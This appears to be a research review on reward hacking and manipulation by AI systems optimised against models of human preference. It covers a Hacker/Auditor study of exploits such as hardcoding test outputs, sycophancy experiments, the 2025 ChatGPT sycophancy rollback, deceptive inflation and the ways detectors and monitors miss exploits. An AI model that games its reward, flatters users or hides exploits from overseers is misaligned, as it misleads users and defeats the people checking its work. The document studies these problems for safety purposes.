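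The result is reassuring about strong biases but gives less evidence about weak ones. The dose was only 2.5 nats, and reinforcement learning against the same preference model could apply a much larger one. The classifier was also noisy, and random labelling errors tend to hide a real trend. Sharma and colleagues found that it sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference, or to answers with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". The rates also don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers selected the prompts for difficulty.

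### Training one model to cheat and another to catch it

Sharma and colleagues knew which bad behaviour they were looking for. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, instead trained a language model, the Hacker, to discover exploits of a frozen reward model. A second and much smaller network, the Auditor, learned to recognise them. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes just before it produces a score, and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker earns

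$$R + \lambda \log A$$

where R is the reward model's score and λ sets the penalty for looking suspicious. It also pays the usual charge for drifting too far from its starting point.

The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are good. Beigi and colleagues therefore rank the answers by (1 − C)·G. G measures how far an answer outscores the one that people preferred for the same prompt. C measures whether, in the reward model's activations, the answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred answer does. An answer is most suspicious when it outscores the preferred answer for different reasons.

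After this contest, the researchers froze the Auditor and used it in ordinary training, multiplying each reward by a power of A. They tested three kinds of exploit: sycophancy (measured by whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees), padding summaries, and cheating on programming tests, for instance by hardcoding the expected outputs. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. For the column headed "retrained", the researchers skipped the Auditor and retrained the reward model on the Hacker's exploits before training the language model.

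| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Retrained | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Summary length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on code tests (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
| Correct code on hidden tests (%) | 31.6 | 37.1 | 36.8 | 38.4 |

Retraining on the recorded exploits removed much of the problem but left cheating on code tests at more than eight times its original rate. Beigi and colleagues' explanation is that a policy can eventually get around a reward model that developers have patched only once. The Auditor was the most effective defence here, and the model's code was also slightly more often correct. But cheating was still almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

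To test detection directly, the researchers collected 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits that had all scored above 0.85. The reward model's average scores for the two groups, 0.91 and 0.89, were too close to tell the groups apart. GPT-4, reading only the text, averaged 0.78 for genuine answers and 0.34 for exploits. The Auditor averaged 0.89 and 0.21.

The paper also reports that the Auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of high-scoring answers, and that its AUC, the chance that it rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit, was 0.79 to 0.84 depending on the task. Error rates that low would imply an AUC of at least 0.85 on the same answers, so the two sets of figures must come from different tests. The AUC figures are the safer guide because they are less favorable to the Auditor.

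### What a search can miss

A developer can only find exploits that the checker can detect. Beigi and colleagues trained an Auditor on one kind of exploit and tested it on another. Detection carried over fairly well between sycophancy and padded summaries, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 between either of those and cheating on code tests. Exploits spread more easily than detection did. A Hacker rewarded only for code raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, so a developer can't assume that an agent which cheats on one task is honest on the rest.

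Searching harder doesn't help when the checker is wrong. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines systems in which one learned model rejects unsafe answers and another picks the highest-scoring answer that remains. The safety model accepts some unsafe answers, and choosing the highest score can then favour them. In a red-teaming loop, answers like these would pass the check and reach the developer labelled as good.

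Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss failures that come from the human preference data itself. If the people who supplied the comparisons liked flattery, the Auditor will have learned to treat flattery as genuine. An independent check is most useful when it relies on something other than human approval, such as hidden tests for code.

A search that finds no exploits also may not hold for long. If a developer checks 10,000 randomly drawn answers and finds no exploit, the true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. That estimate applies only to the answers the model gives now, and further training may make very different answers common. Repairing the human model also makes the estimate out of date, because retraining changes its scores on many kinds of answers and may introduce new errors.

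### The same search with live people

Running Sharma and colleagues' test on people would require ratings for 360 × 32 = 11,520 answers, which would cost less than $12,000 at a dollar per rating. A search of that size would be affordable, but one at 10 nats would need over 21 million ratings and be too expensive. Each answer would also need several raters because individual raters disagree so much.

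The harder problem is the harm the search could do to the people taking part. To choose their prompts, Sharma and colleagues had Haiku write 36,000 answers under instructions that included confirming users' suspicions and taking their side unequivocally, especially when they seemed distressed. To run the same search with people, researchers would have to give such answers to people in the middle of a divorce or a breakdown and record which ones pleased them most. Each round would also build on the last, so the people in the final round would be exposed to the most effective manipulation the researchers could find.

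Informed consent complicates the measurement. People who know that an assistant may try to manipulate them are likely to read it more suspiciously than a customer would, so researchers who want natural reactions must hide something. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study's value justifies it and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. It forbids deceiving people about research that is likely to cause severe emotional distress, and it requires researchers to explain the deception as early as they can. A good human model weakens the case for deceiving people because it may be a feasible alternative.

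In a disputed experiment in 2024 and 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI to post more than a thousand comments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview over several months, without users' knowledge or consent. People on the forum post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Some of the AI comments were written as invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor, and some drew on guesses about the original poster's age, gender and politics. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

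The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers contacted them. The researchers argued that the question was important, that they had read each comment before posting it, and that a realistic test required that people not know about it. The moderators replied that the researchers had manipulated people who never agreed to take part. The university warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

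Real people awarded the deltas, and the early results suggested that the AI comments earned them far more often than human ones. But a delta shows only that someone changed their mind, not whether they were better off for it. Someone who changed their mind because of a rape survivor's story would probably have wanted to know that the story was invented. Debriefing could not have fixed this, because the researchers could write to the people who had posted but had no way to reach everyone who had only read the comments.

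Even a proper debriefing may not undo an experiment's effect on its participants. In a 1975 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, people sorted real suicide notes from fake ones and received made-up scores for their skill. After learning that the scores were invented, they still rated their ability in line with them.

Persuasion can be measured in people who have agreed to take part in a study. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), which used consenting participants, AI systems beat champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This weakens the argument that studies of persuasion need unaware participants, at least for short conversations. It doesn't show what happens when people rely on an assistant for months. Persuasion also isn't always manipulation, since a donor may be glad to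 have given.

Milder tests can hide part of their purpose at less risk. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) added dark patterns, designs that trick people into choices they didn't intend, to real shopping and service websites and recruited 29 people to carry out tasks on the altered pages. Most did not notice that the researchers had planted anything. Participants avoided pre-ticked options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided fake reviews and guilt-tripping messages more than 85% of the time. Five AI agents tested on the same benchmark were especially susceptible to the same three tricks, and the researchers suggest that agents might eventually stand in for people in such tests.

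Twenty-nine people are enough to reveal a common weakness, but far too few to search thousands of variants for the most effective one or to learn much about unusual users. Ethics committees also tend to keep vulnerable people out of risky studies, which protects them during the research but means that nobody learns how the agent affects them. A developer can study those effects on simulated vulnerable users without putting anyone at risk, if the simulation is accurate.

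### Does an offline search really harm nobody?

The claim is nearly true during the search itself, although someone may have to read the worst outputs to check them. Sharma and colleagues put a warning about distressing content at the start of their paper. The claim fails if the agent acts in the real world. A booking agent that tried 32 approaches on a real restaurant's system could take tables from other diners 32 times.

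The loop also produces a language model that has learned to exploit the judge while avoiding detection. Beigi and colleagues' Hacker is useful in the experiment, but accidentally releasing it would be bad.

Skipping a trial with people to avoid hurting them may lead to more harm after release. Suppose an exploit survives the offline search because the checker doesn't recognise it, and it harms one in every thousand real users. If the developer releases the agent to a million users and nobody notices the exploit, it harms about a thousand people who never agreed to the risk. A trial with 3,000 consenting people would harm about three, with a 95% chance of at least one case.

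A cautious developer would search offline first, so that volunteers are not exposed to exploits a program can find, and then run a small trial with consent, follow-up and help for anyone harmed. The trial protects later users only if someone recognises those three cases, and people an agent has persuaded may be quite happy with the agent.

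## The signs that manipulated people leave, and when they leave none

The case for live judges rests largely on people's ability to object, whether by writing an angry message, clicking thumbs down or closing the account. Before a developer hears of a problem this way, the person has to notice that something is wrong, blame the agent for it, and take the trouble to report it. The chance of a complaint is therefore a product:

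$$P(\text{complaint}) = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{blame} \mid \text{notice}) \times P(\text{report} \mid \text{notice, blame})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of manipulated users notice the manipulation, half of those blame the agent, and a tenth of those report it. Then 1% of manipulated users complain. An ordinary fault, such as a crash in the middle of an answer, is much easier to notice. If everyone notices the crash and 80% blame the agent, 8% complain at the same reporting rate. A developer who used the complaint rate for crashes to estimate the number of manipulated users from their complaints would underestimate it by a factor of eight.

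### Whether people notice

Manipulation often works by changing what a person believes, and the changed belief then hides the damage. Sharma and colleagues used invented conversations to test a preference model, but they also sampled over 500,000 real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, that users had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. They had Claude Opus 4.5 look for disempowerment potential, which is the risk of the effects on beliefs, values and decisions described in the previous section, and for signs in the text that one of these effects had happened.

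Ratings were above average for moderate or severe potential of every kind. The share of thumbs-up was also above average when the text showed that users had adopted a false belief, but it was well below average when they had acted against their values or taken on a moral judgement that wasn't theirs.

A separate analysis of 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 helps explain the split. Some users had come to believe that intelligence agencies were watching them, or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. They thanked Claude, and some went on to end relationships or confront the supposed conspirators. Most still believed the story when the conversation ended. Other users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Signs of adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations,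 more than two and a half times the 0.018% that showed signs of regrettable action. Users tend to rate the first kind of conversation highly and the second badly.

The ratings are partly a result of the method. Opus often identified actions against a user's values from expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation rarely click thumbs up. It often identified adopted beliefs from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which satisfied people make. The result for disempowerment potential is more reliable because that label depends less on how pleased the user sounded. It still has no comparison group, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The classifier's accuracy is also hard to judge. Over 95% of its labels fell within one level of a human's label, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

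Sharma and colleagues regard their counts of actual harm as lower bounds, because they could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. The counts leave out, for example, a user who sent a message, lost a friend over it and never went back to Claude. Signs of actual harm were most common among users who treated Claude as an authority or felt strongly attached to it, who are presumably the least inclined to complain about it.

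### Flattery in randomised experiments

Randomly assigning people to different AI models provides the comparison that the thumbs data lack. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 participants each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds. Half were randomly assigned to a model that endorsed what they had done about as often as commercial assistants do, and the other half to a model that disapproved.

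People who had talked to the flattering model felt more strongly that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions, so everything a developer would normally measure favoured the flattering model.

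In the other experiment, participants imagined themselves in quarrels that a Reddit community had already judged, always against the person they were playing. The effects on judgement were larger here. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Science*, added a third experiment in which 801 people also imagined themselves in quarrels. Across the experiments, people rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% of those who had received disapproving answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

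The harm is clearest in the imagined quarrels, where a crowd had found the participant in the wrong. Nobody had judged the real quarrels, so some participants may have been right to stand firm. The study had no neutral group because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so part of the 9% may come from participants marking down critical replies. Participants gave their ratings straight after the conversation, so the study didn't measure whether anyone regretted the advice a month later.

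### Whom people blame

A person who does notice a bad outcome may blame the wrong party. If an assistant like the one Williams and colleagues trained falsely told a real traveller that a flight was booked, the traveller might well blame the airline and complain to its staff instead of to the assistant's developer.

Flattery probably leads people to blame the other person in a quarrel. If an assistant makes someone surer that they are right and the quarrel then gets worse, the natural conclusion is that the other person is unreasonable. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which makes the assistant seem impartial.

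Some manipulated people blame themselves. Among users who regretted sending messages Claude had written, a typical remark was "I should have listened to my own intuition", though some accused the assistant of making them do stupid things. A developer can find self-blame by reading the conversations, but not by counting complaints.

### Whether people report it

The best figures on reporting come from consumer fraud, where someone also gains by misleading the victim. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used surveys that the US Federal Trade Commission sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. About 45% of victims had complained to someone beyond family and friends. About 30% had complained to the seller or manufacturer, about 12% to a bank, card company or other payment service, and only 4.8% to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body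 that handles complaints about companies.

Victims complained much more often when the fraud was easy to notice. Among people billed for something they had never agreed to buy, 61% complained to somebody, as did 58% of those who paid for goods that never came. Fewer than 20% of people who paid for a fraudulent computer repair did, probably because their computers worked afterward and they had little reason to suspect that the fault had never existed. Fewer than 1% of those who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product complained to an agency or Better Business Bureau, although such products were among the most common frauds in the FTC's 2017 survey.

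The developer of an assistant is in the seller's position, so the closest parallel is the share of fraud victims who complained to the seller or manufacturer. Anderson found that this share ranged from 43% for goods that never arrived to 6% for fraudulent computer repairs. Manipulation probably resembles the repairs more than the missing goods.

A survey can count only the frauds that people can describe. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, avoided this limit by using nine legal cases in which the FTC, Raval's employer, had a list of the affected customers. Raval matched these lists with a national database of complaints from government agencies and Better Business Bureaus.

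There were between 0.35 and 7.3 complaints per 1,000 victims in the five cases with average losses of roughly $30 to $110, and between 28 and 144 in the four cases with losses of about $500 or more. The largest case had 12.3 million victims and 4,271 complaints, or about one for every 2,900 people. The database doesn't include complaints that went only to the seller, so these rates are lower than a seller would see. But Raval used only cases with at least 150 complaints, which leaves out any fraud that hardly anyone reported.

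A manipulative assistant that harms each user a little is more like the fraud with 12.3 million victims than the frauds that cost people thousands of dollars. It may do great harm in total and still draw few complaints.

Some victims are less likely to complain than others. Raval estimates that complaints per victim fall by 61% as a neighbourhood's share of Black residents goes from 0 to 100%, and by 43% as its share of Hispanic residents does. The gap appeared whether victims had lost tens of dollars or thousands. People who lose thousands usually know it and have good reason to find out where to complain, so Raval doubts that missing information explains the gap and thinks lower social trust is more likely. Raval proposes giving more weight to complaints from under-reporting areas, about double for mostly Black neighbourhoods. A developer would need a list of known victims to calculate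 such weights, and nobody has one for manipulation. An agent that manipulated only people who seldom complain would be even harder to catch.

The FTC is very unsure how much fraud goes unreported. People aged 60 and over reported losing about $2.4 billion in 2024, but the agency estimated their real losses at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, according to the Fox Business article *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*. On those figures, victims reported between about 3% and 24% of the money they lost.

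### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a markedly sycophantic new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published eight days later, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, and OpenAI thinks each may have contributed. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Nathan Lambert guesses in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict the clicks and that GPT-4o then over-optimised against it. If so, both failures occurred. People liked being flattered, and training against a fixed model of their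 preferences made GPT-4o flatter them much more.

Before the release, OpenAI had checked the new version in several ways:

- Offline evaluations, which cover areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and the results suggested that they liked it.
- Experienced staff held hands-on conversations with the model. Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concern was mostly with tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

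None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. Managers gave more weight to the good test results than to a few people's unease.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday. It monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the earlier version that took about 24 hours. Lambert says the episode lasted about three and a half days and describes a "huge backlash" from the public. OpenAI does not say which signal was decisive.

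The testers had the earliest warning, but it was too vague to act on with confidence. The A/B test had a more basic flaw, because it tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and flattery tends to improve all of these, as the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest. A larger test would only have made the company more confident of the wrong answer. The test needed a measure that flattery cannot improve, such as how often the model sides with someone who is clearly in the wrong.

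That measure can be taken offline, without live users. Cheng and colleagues gave eleven models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. According to an LLM judge, the models endorsed what the writer had done in 51% of cases on average. A developer can repeat a test like this on every new version. Cheng and colleagues published theirs after the episode, but researchers already knew about sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing.

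It is less clear why live users complained within two days when the test users had not. There were far more of them, so even a small share of unhappy people produced many complaints. A compliment that pleases the first time may also annoy by the twentieth. Probably the most important difference was that live users could show each other the replies. Someone who reads a stranger's conversation hasn't been flattered and may find the same reply absurd. Lambert quotes a similar point from the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer.

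The case supports live detection, but only for a failure that was widespread and easy to see. Two days was also long enough to expose many millions of people, even though ChatGPT had fewer users in April than the more than 800 million per week that Sharma and colleagues cite for that October.

### How long complaints take to add up

A rarer failure can stay hidden among ordinary complaints for a long time. In an invented example, an assistant has a million conversations a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are manipulative. That rate is close to the 0.076% of conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs. If users complain about 1% of the manipulative conversations, they send in 10 such complaints a day, along with 5,000 about other things.

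The 5,000 varies by chance. If complaints arrive independently, the standard deviation of a daily count is its square root, about 71, so 10 extra complaints are invisible on any one day. Over T days the extra complaints add up to sT, where s is the number per day, while the chance variation in the B other complaints a day grows only as √(BT). The extra complaints reach three standard deviations, a common threshold for taking a signal seriously, when sT = 3√(BT), or

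$$T = \frac{9B}{s^2}$$

With B = 5,000 and s = 10, that takes 450 days and 450,000 manipulative conversations. On day 450, the total has only about a 50% chance of being past the threshold.

Sorting the complaints greatly changes the result. Suppose staff or a program sorts them into classes, and the class for misleading or manipulative answers normally gets 25 a day. Then B = 25, and the 10 extra complaints a day reach the threshold in two to three days.

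The wait depends on the square of s, so it is very sensitive to how readily people complain. In the table, only the complaint rate varies. The highest rate is the share of victims who complained to the seller about a fraudulent computer repair, and the lowest comes from Raval's largest case.

| Share of manipulative conversations that lead to a complaint | Wait, all complaints pooled | Wait, complaints sorted | Manipulative conversations before the sorted signal |
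|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12 days | under a day | under 1,000 |
| 1% | 450 days | 2 to 3 days | about 2,250 |
| 0.1% | about 120 years | 225 days | 225,000 |
| 0.035% | about 1,000 years | 5 years | 1.8 million |

The same formula fits the speed of the ChatGPT case. If 10% of the million conversations were manipulative and users still complained about 1% of those, that would add 1,000 complaints a day, and even the pooled count would pass the threshold in about an hour.

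In practice the waits would be longer than those in the table, which assumes that the developer knows the normal level exactly and that it never changes. Ten extra complaints are only 0.2% of the pooled total, and a minor outage or a wave of new users could easily cause a rise of that size. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during 2025, most sharply around June, but they could not tell whether the cause was new models, a change in who was giving feedback, or people growing more willing to confide in Claude.

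Sorting can also put complaints in the wrong class, and if half of the relevant ones are misplaced, the wait becomes four times as long. OpenAI's testers attributed their unease to tone and style, and complaints about the same model could easily have been classed that way too. Having many classes also produces more false alarms. A developer who kept 200 classes and checked each every three days would expect a false three-sigma alarm about once every week or two.

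A developer can ask users about manipulation instead of waiting for them to report it. Raval mentions research on Airbnb, the home-rental site, in which payments to guests for leaving reviews reduced the under-reporting of bad stays. But asking users at random doesn't help much when the failure is rare. If the developer in the example wrote to 10,000 users a week after their conversations, about 10 of them would have had a manipulative one. Given the chances of noticing and blaming used at the start of this section, one of those 10 would blame the agent, even if everybody replied. Asking people whose conversations a classifier had flagged would work better, but the developer would already have to suspect what is wrong.

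### People learn, and warn each other

Complaint rates can also rise without any effort by the developer. A user who has been misled once by an assistant will probably read its next reply more warily, and may tell friends or post the exchange online. The FTC relies on this kind of sharing when it encourages older people to pass on fraud warnings to family and friends. Once a failure has a familiar name, more people recognise it in their own conversations and know whom to blame. If a warning doubles the complaint rate, the wait in the formula falls to a quarter of its previous length.

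This doesn't happen with a fixed human model, which makes the same mistake until the developer finds it and retrains the model. People keep looking for failures without the developer's prompting, and they can find ones that nobody had thought to test for.

However, people can learn about manipulation only after somebody notices it, and users who are more willing to return to a model after it flatters them are likely to recommend it. Someone who does become uneasy may just stop using the assistant, and the developer then loses a customer without learning why.

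A warning may not protect the people who hear it, either. In the experiment that Cheng and colleagues added in 2026, an AI wrote all of the advice, but some participants believed that a person had written it. Those who knew it came from an AI trusted the advice less and rated its quality lower, but flattery made them just as sure that they were in the right.

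## Why an exploit of a human model can look like a good outcome

A human model never complains, asks for its money back or warns a friend. When an agent exploits an error in one, the developer has only the log to go on, and the log may look just as it would if the agent had done well. The argument has four steps:

1. The human model is fixed, so it keeps making the same mistake and never finds out.
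2. Training selects the agent for M, the human model's score.
3. The developer's record holds only the agent's outputs and M.
4. A successful exploit therefore leaves the same record as a real success, which is an output with a high M.

If this is right, a high score isn't very reassuring. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of outputs are exploits, and that all of the exploits and a fifth of the other outputs score highly. Then 21% of the high-scoring outputs are exploits, so a developer who selects only those outputs ends up with a set in which exploits are about four times as common as before.

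### How well the steps hold up

Developers usually freeze the human model during a training run, so the first step is mostly accurate. But Su found that a repeated mistake also leaves a pattern in the outputs.

Training selects for M, but it doesn't particularly favor exploits if the agent can give good answers that the human model scores highly. It favors exploits when they score higher than honest work or are easier to find.

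Scott Emmons, an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors have proved a result about human raters who see only part of what an agent does. Emmons gave an example to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who has to clean the house but wants to go out and play can impress his parents in two ways. He can sweep the dirt under the couch, which makes the house look cleaner than it is. Or he can carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him at work, even though the route is longer and he keeps walking in front of their television.

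Emmons calls the first behaviour deceptive inflation, in which an agent makes raters overestimate the outcome more than a truly optimal agent would, and its behaviour looks better to them than the optimal agent's. He calls the second overjustification, in which the agent corrects the raters' underestimates but does the real task worse as a result. By the theorem, an agent that looks as good as possible to its raters but isn't truly optimal must be doing at least one of these things.

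This result strengthens the fourth step. When deceptive inflation occurs, the bad outcome looks better than the best possible outcome, so a developer who compares two agents by their scores will choose the wrong one. The agent can find this behaviour by trial and error, without a theory of what its raters believe. However, the theorem is about perfectly optimised agents, and real training stops well short of that.

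The third step is the easiest to attack, because developers can record much more than outputs and scores. In a full simulation, such as the one in which Williams and colleagues' assistant lied about bookings, the log can include whether each booking went through. Developers can also read a model's internal activations, but the results so far are mixed. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. It had been almost perfect (an AUC of 99.3%) at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. On their own models, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, the probe did little better than guessing, even after they tried many versions. Beigi and colleagues' Auditor did better with activations, but it was trained on examples of the exploits it was looking for.

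Some facts never reach any log, though, such as the loss to the diner whose table Dragan's booking agent took.

An exploit and a success may get identical scores, but their outputs usually differ, and detecting the exploit depends on whether a reviewer can see the difference.

### Absurd, plausible and shared errors

Exploits fall roughly into three groups, based on how they look to someone reading the outputs. The first two examples below come from Wen and colleagues' comparison of earlier work with their own.

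| How the exploit looks | Example | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Absurd | A boat in a video game circles endlessly, hitting the same target for points | A glance |
| Plausible but wrong | A chatbot trained on upvotes from a question-and-answer site writes longer, worse answers | A careful reader or an answer key |
| Wrong in a way people also miss | A program passes every test a reviewer thinks of writing, and fails others | A reference check that doesn't rely on the reviewer |

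The boat's behaviour was absurd partly because its judge was a game score and not a model of a person. A game score doesn't resemble a human reader's judgement, so an agent that maximises it has no reason to produce anything a reader would accept. Wen and colleagues make a similar point about people. During training, the agent gets the human model's score directly but never gets the verdicts of the people who will read its work. To fool those people, it has to find an exploit of the model that happens to work on them too. This report calls that transfer.

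Exploits of better human models should transfer to real people more often. A crude proxy makes many mistakes that no person would make. A reward model trained on extensive human judgement makes fewer of those, and a larger share of its remaining mistakes are ones it learned from people. Improving a human model therefore probably makes exploits rarer but also harder for a reviewer to see.

Lists of known exploits misrepresent how common each group is, because an exploit is listed only if somebody notices it. Suppose that 300 exploits exist, 100 in each group, and that reviewers find 95% of the absurd ones, 50% of the plausible ones and 5% of those that people also miss. The last group then makes up only 5 of the 150 exploits on the list, but 95 of the 150 that remain undiscovered.

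The numbers are invented, and the reasoning is easy to misuse, because we would see few hidden exploits whether they were common or rare. To measure how common they are, researchers need tasks with known answers, so they can check outputs against those answers and find the wrong ones however good they look.

### Siren worlds

A thought experiment about superintelligent AI gives an extreme case of the hidden group. Suppose an AI is secretly malicious, and people allow it only to propose future worlds for them to inspect and approve. The inspectors apply their values, their yardsticks and clever checks for a catch, but any such inspection is far simpler than a whole world. The AI can therefore design a "siren world", which passes the inspection but contains a huge amount of misery where nobody will look.

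If siren worlds are possible, anyone who searches all possible worlds for the one that best passes inspection could find one, even with no malicious designer involved. The search could also find what the thought experiment calls a marketing world, which hides no deliberate evil but in which everything serves to impress the inspector. A genuinely good world would tend to score lower, because its inhabitants wouldn't devote themselves to demonstrating their happiness. Adding more checks doesn't help much, because a search for worlds that pass a summary, an automated test and a human inspector will favour worlds that are good at passing all three.

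If we replace the worlds with an agent's outputs and the inspection with a human model, this becomes the argument at the start of the section, with the search pushed as far as possible.

Critics have objected that the argument shows only that a highly rated world can be bad, not that it is more likely to be bad than one with a middling rating. The reply is that this depends on whether the search is large enough to include a marketing world. If one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world, a random sample of 10^110 worlds will contain about ten billion acceptable worlds and almost certainly no deceptive ones. A much larger search would include both, and the deceptive ones might be rated highest.

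The recommended remedy is therefore to search less, for instance by taking the first acceptable world or choosing among the outcomes of a few real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no choices give about 33 million possible futures, which is probably too few to include a marketing world, as long as nobody has designed the options to pass inspection. Best-of-N sampling with a small N is a modest version of the same idea. Nobody knows the frequencies for whole worlds, but researchers can measure what happens with language models as they search harder.

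### When the measure includes the complaints

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a slower version of the problem that doesn't require extreme search. He argues that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work, but this method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded.

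Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, so that society gets more and more of whatever it measures. At first, people notice when a measure goes wrong and replace it or add rules against the abuse. Over time, the systems become too complicated for people to correct in this way, and other systems pursuing easy measures make the corrections instead. He thinks there may never be a clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

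One of his examples applies to live judges. He imagines a police force that sets out to reduce complaints and make people feel safer, but ends up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Complaints are useful evidence only while nobody is optimising for fewer of them. If a company trained its assistant to minimise complaints, it would turn the main advantage of live judges into another score, and its complaint record could become as uninformative as M.

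Christiano's prediction covers decades and whole institutions, and he supports it with reasoning rather than data. But his claim that people catch the early failures fits what has happened so far with language models, including the sycophantic ChatGPT update of 2025.

### The overoptimisation curves

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the small reward model's score kept rising after real quality had peaked, so watching for a drop in M would not reveal the exploit.

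For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed a slightly different formula from the one for best-of-N:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The real gain peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and falls to zero at log d = α/β. Between these two points d grows by a factor of e, so the KL divergence grows about 7.4 times. For best-of-N, the KL divergence grows four times between the peak and zero. A developer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement over that range while all of the real gain disappeared.

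Developers often add a KL penalty to prevent such exploits, but in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs the penalty made the proxy score more misleading. For a given KL divergence, it raised that score without measurably improving the score from the large reward model that stood in for human judgment.

Later work extended those 2022 results to methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods follow the same curve when GPT-4's preferences are the measure of real quality. The formula above fitted the data with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length, a well-known weakness of such training, didn't remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse. These methods have no reward model whose score a developer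 could replay, so the developer has even less to inspect.

Aouad and colleagues, whose limit on real gains came up earlier, also needed a reference check to find the peak, where quality stopped improving. They tried up to 8,192 answers per prompt and measured quality with the 70-billion-parameter model that stood in for people. A developer with only one of their small reward models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, couldn't have found the peak. It still grew slowly with more comparisons when they made the labels so noisy that a third of them changed.

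Their limit does give a stopping rule that needs no reference check. Developers stop when the KL divergence reaches about log(pM), where M here is the number of comparisons and p is the share of relevant answers. With 300,000 comparisons and a p of one in a thousand, that is 5.7 nats. Developers can't easily measure p, but because of the logarithm, a bad estimate changes the stopping point fairly little. Aouad and colleagues haven't tested their results with real human preferences.

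All of these experiments treat the large model that stands in for people as correct by definition, so if it rates a bad answer highly, the experiment counts the answer as good. The curves can therefore show M separating from H, the uninfluenced verdict, but not both of them separating from V, the real value of the outcome, so errors that people share are counted as progress.

### People who approved more wrong answers

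Wen and colleagues studied these shared errors directly, using real people and tasks with known answers. Besides the programming task already mentioned, they had a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset, choose between two answers to a question about it, and argue for its choice. They trained the model with two different reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and one that had learned from general chat preferences.

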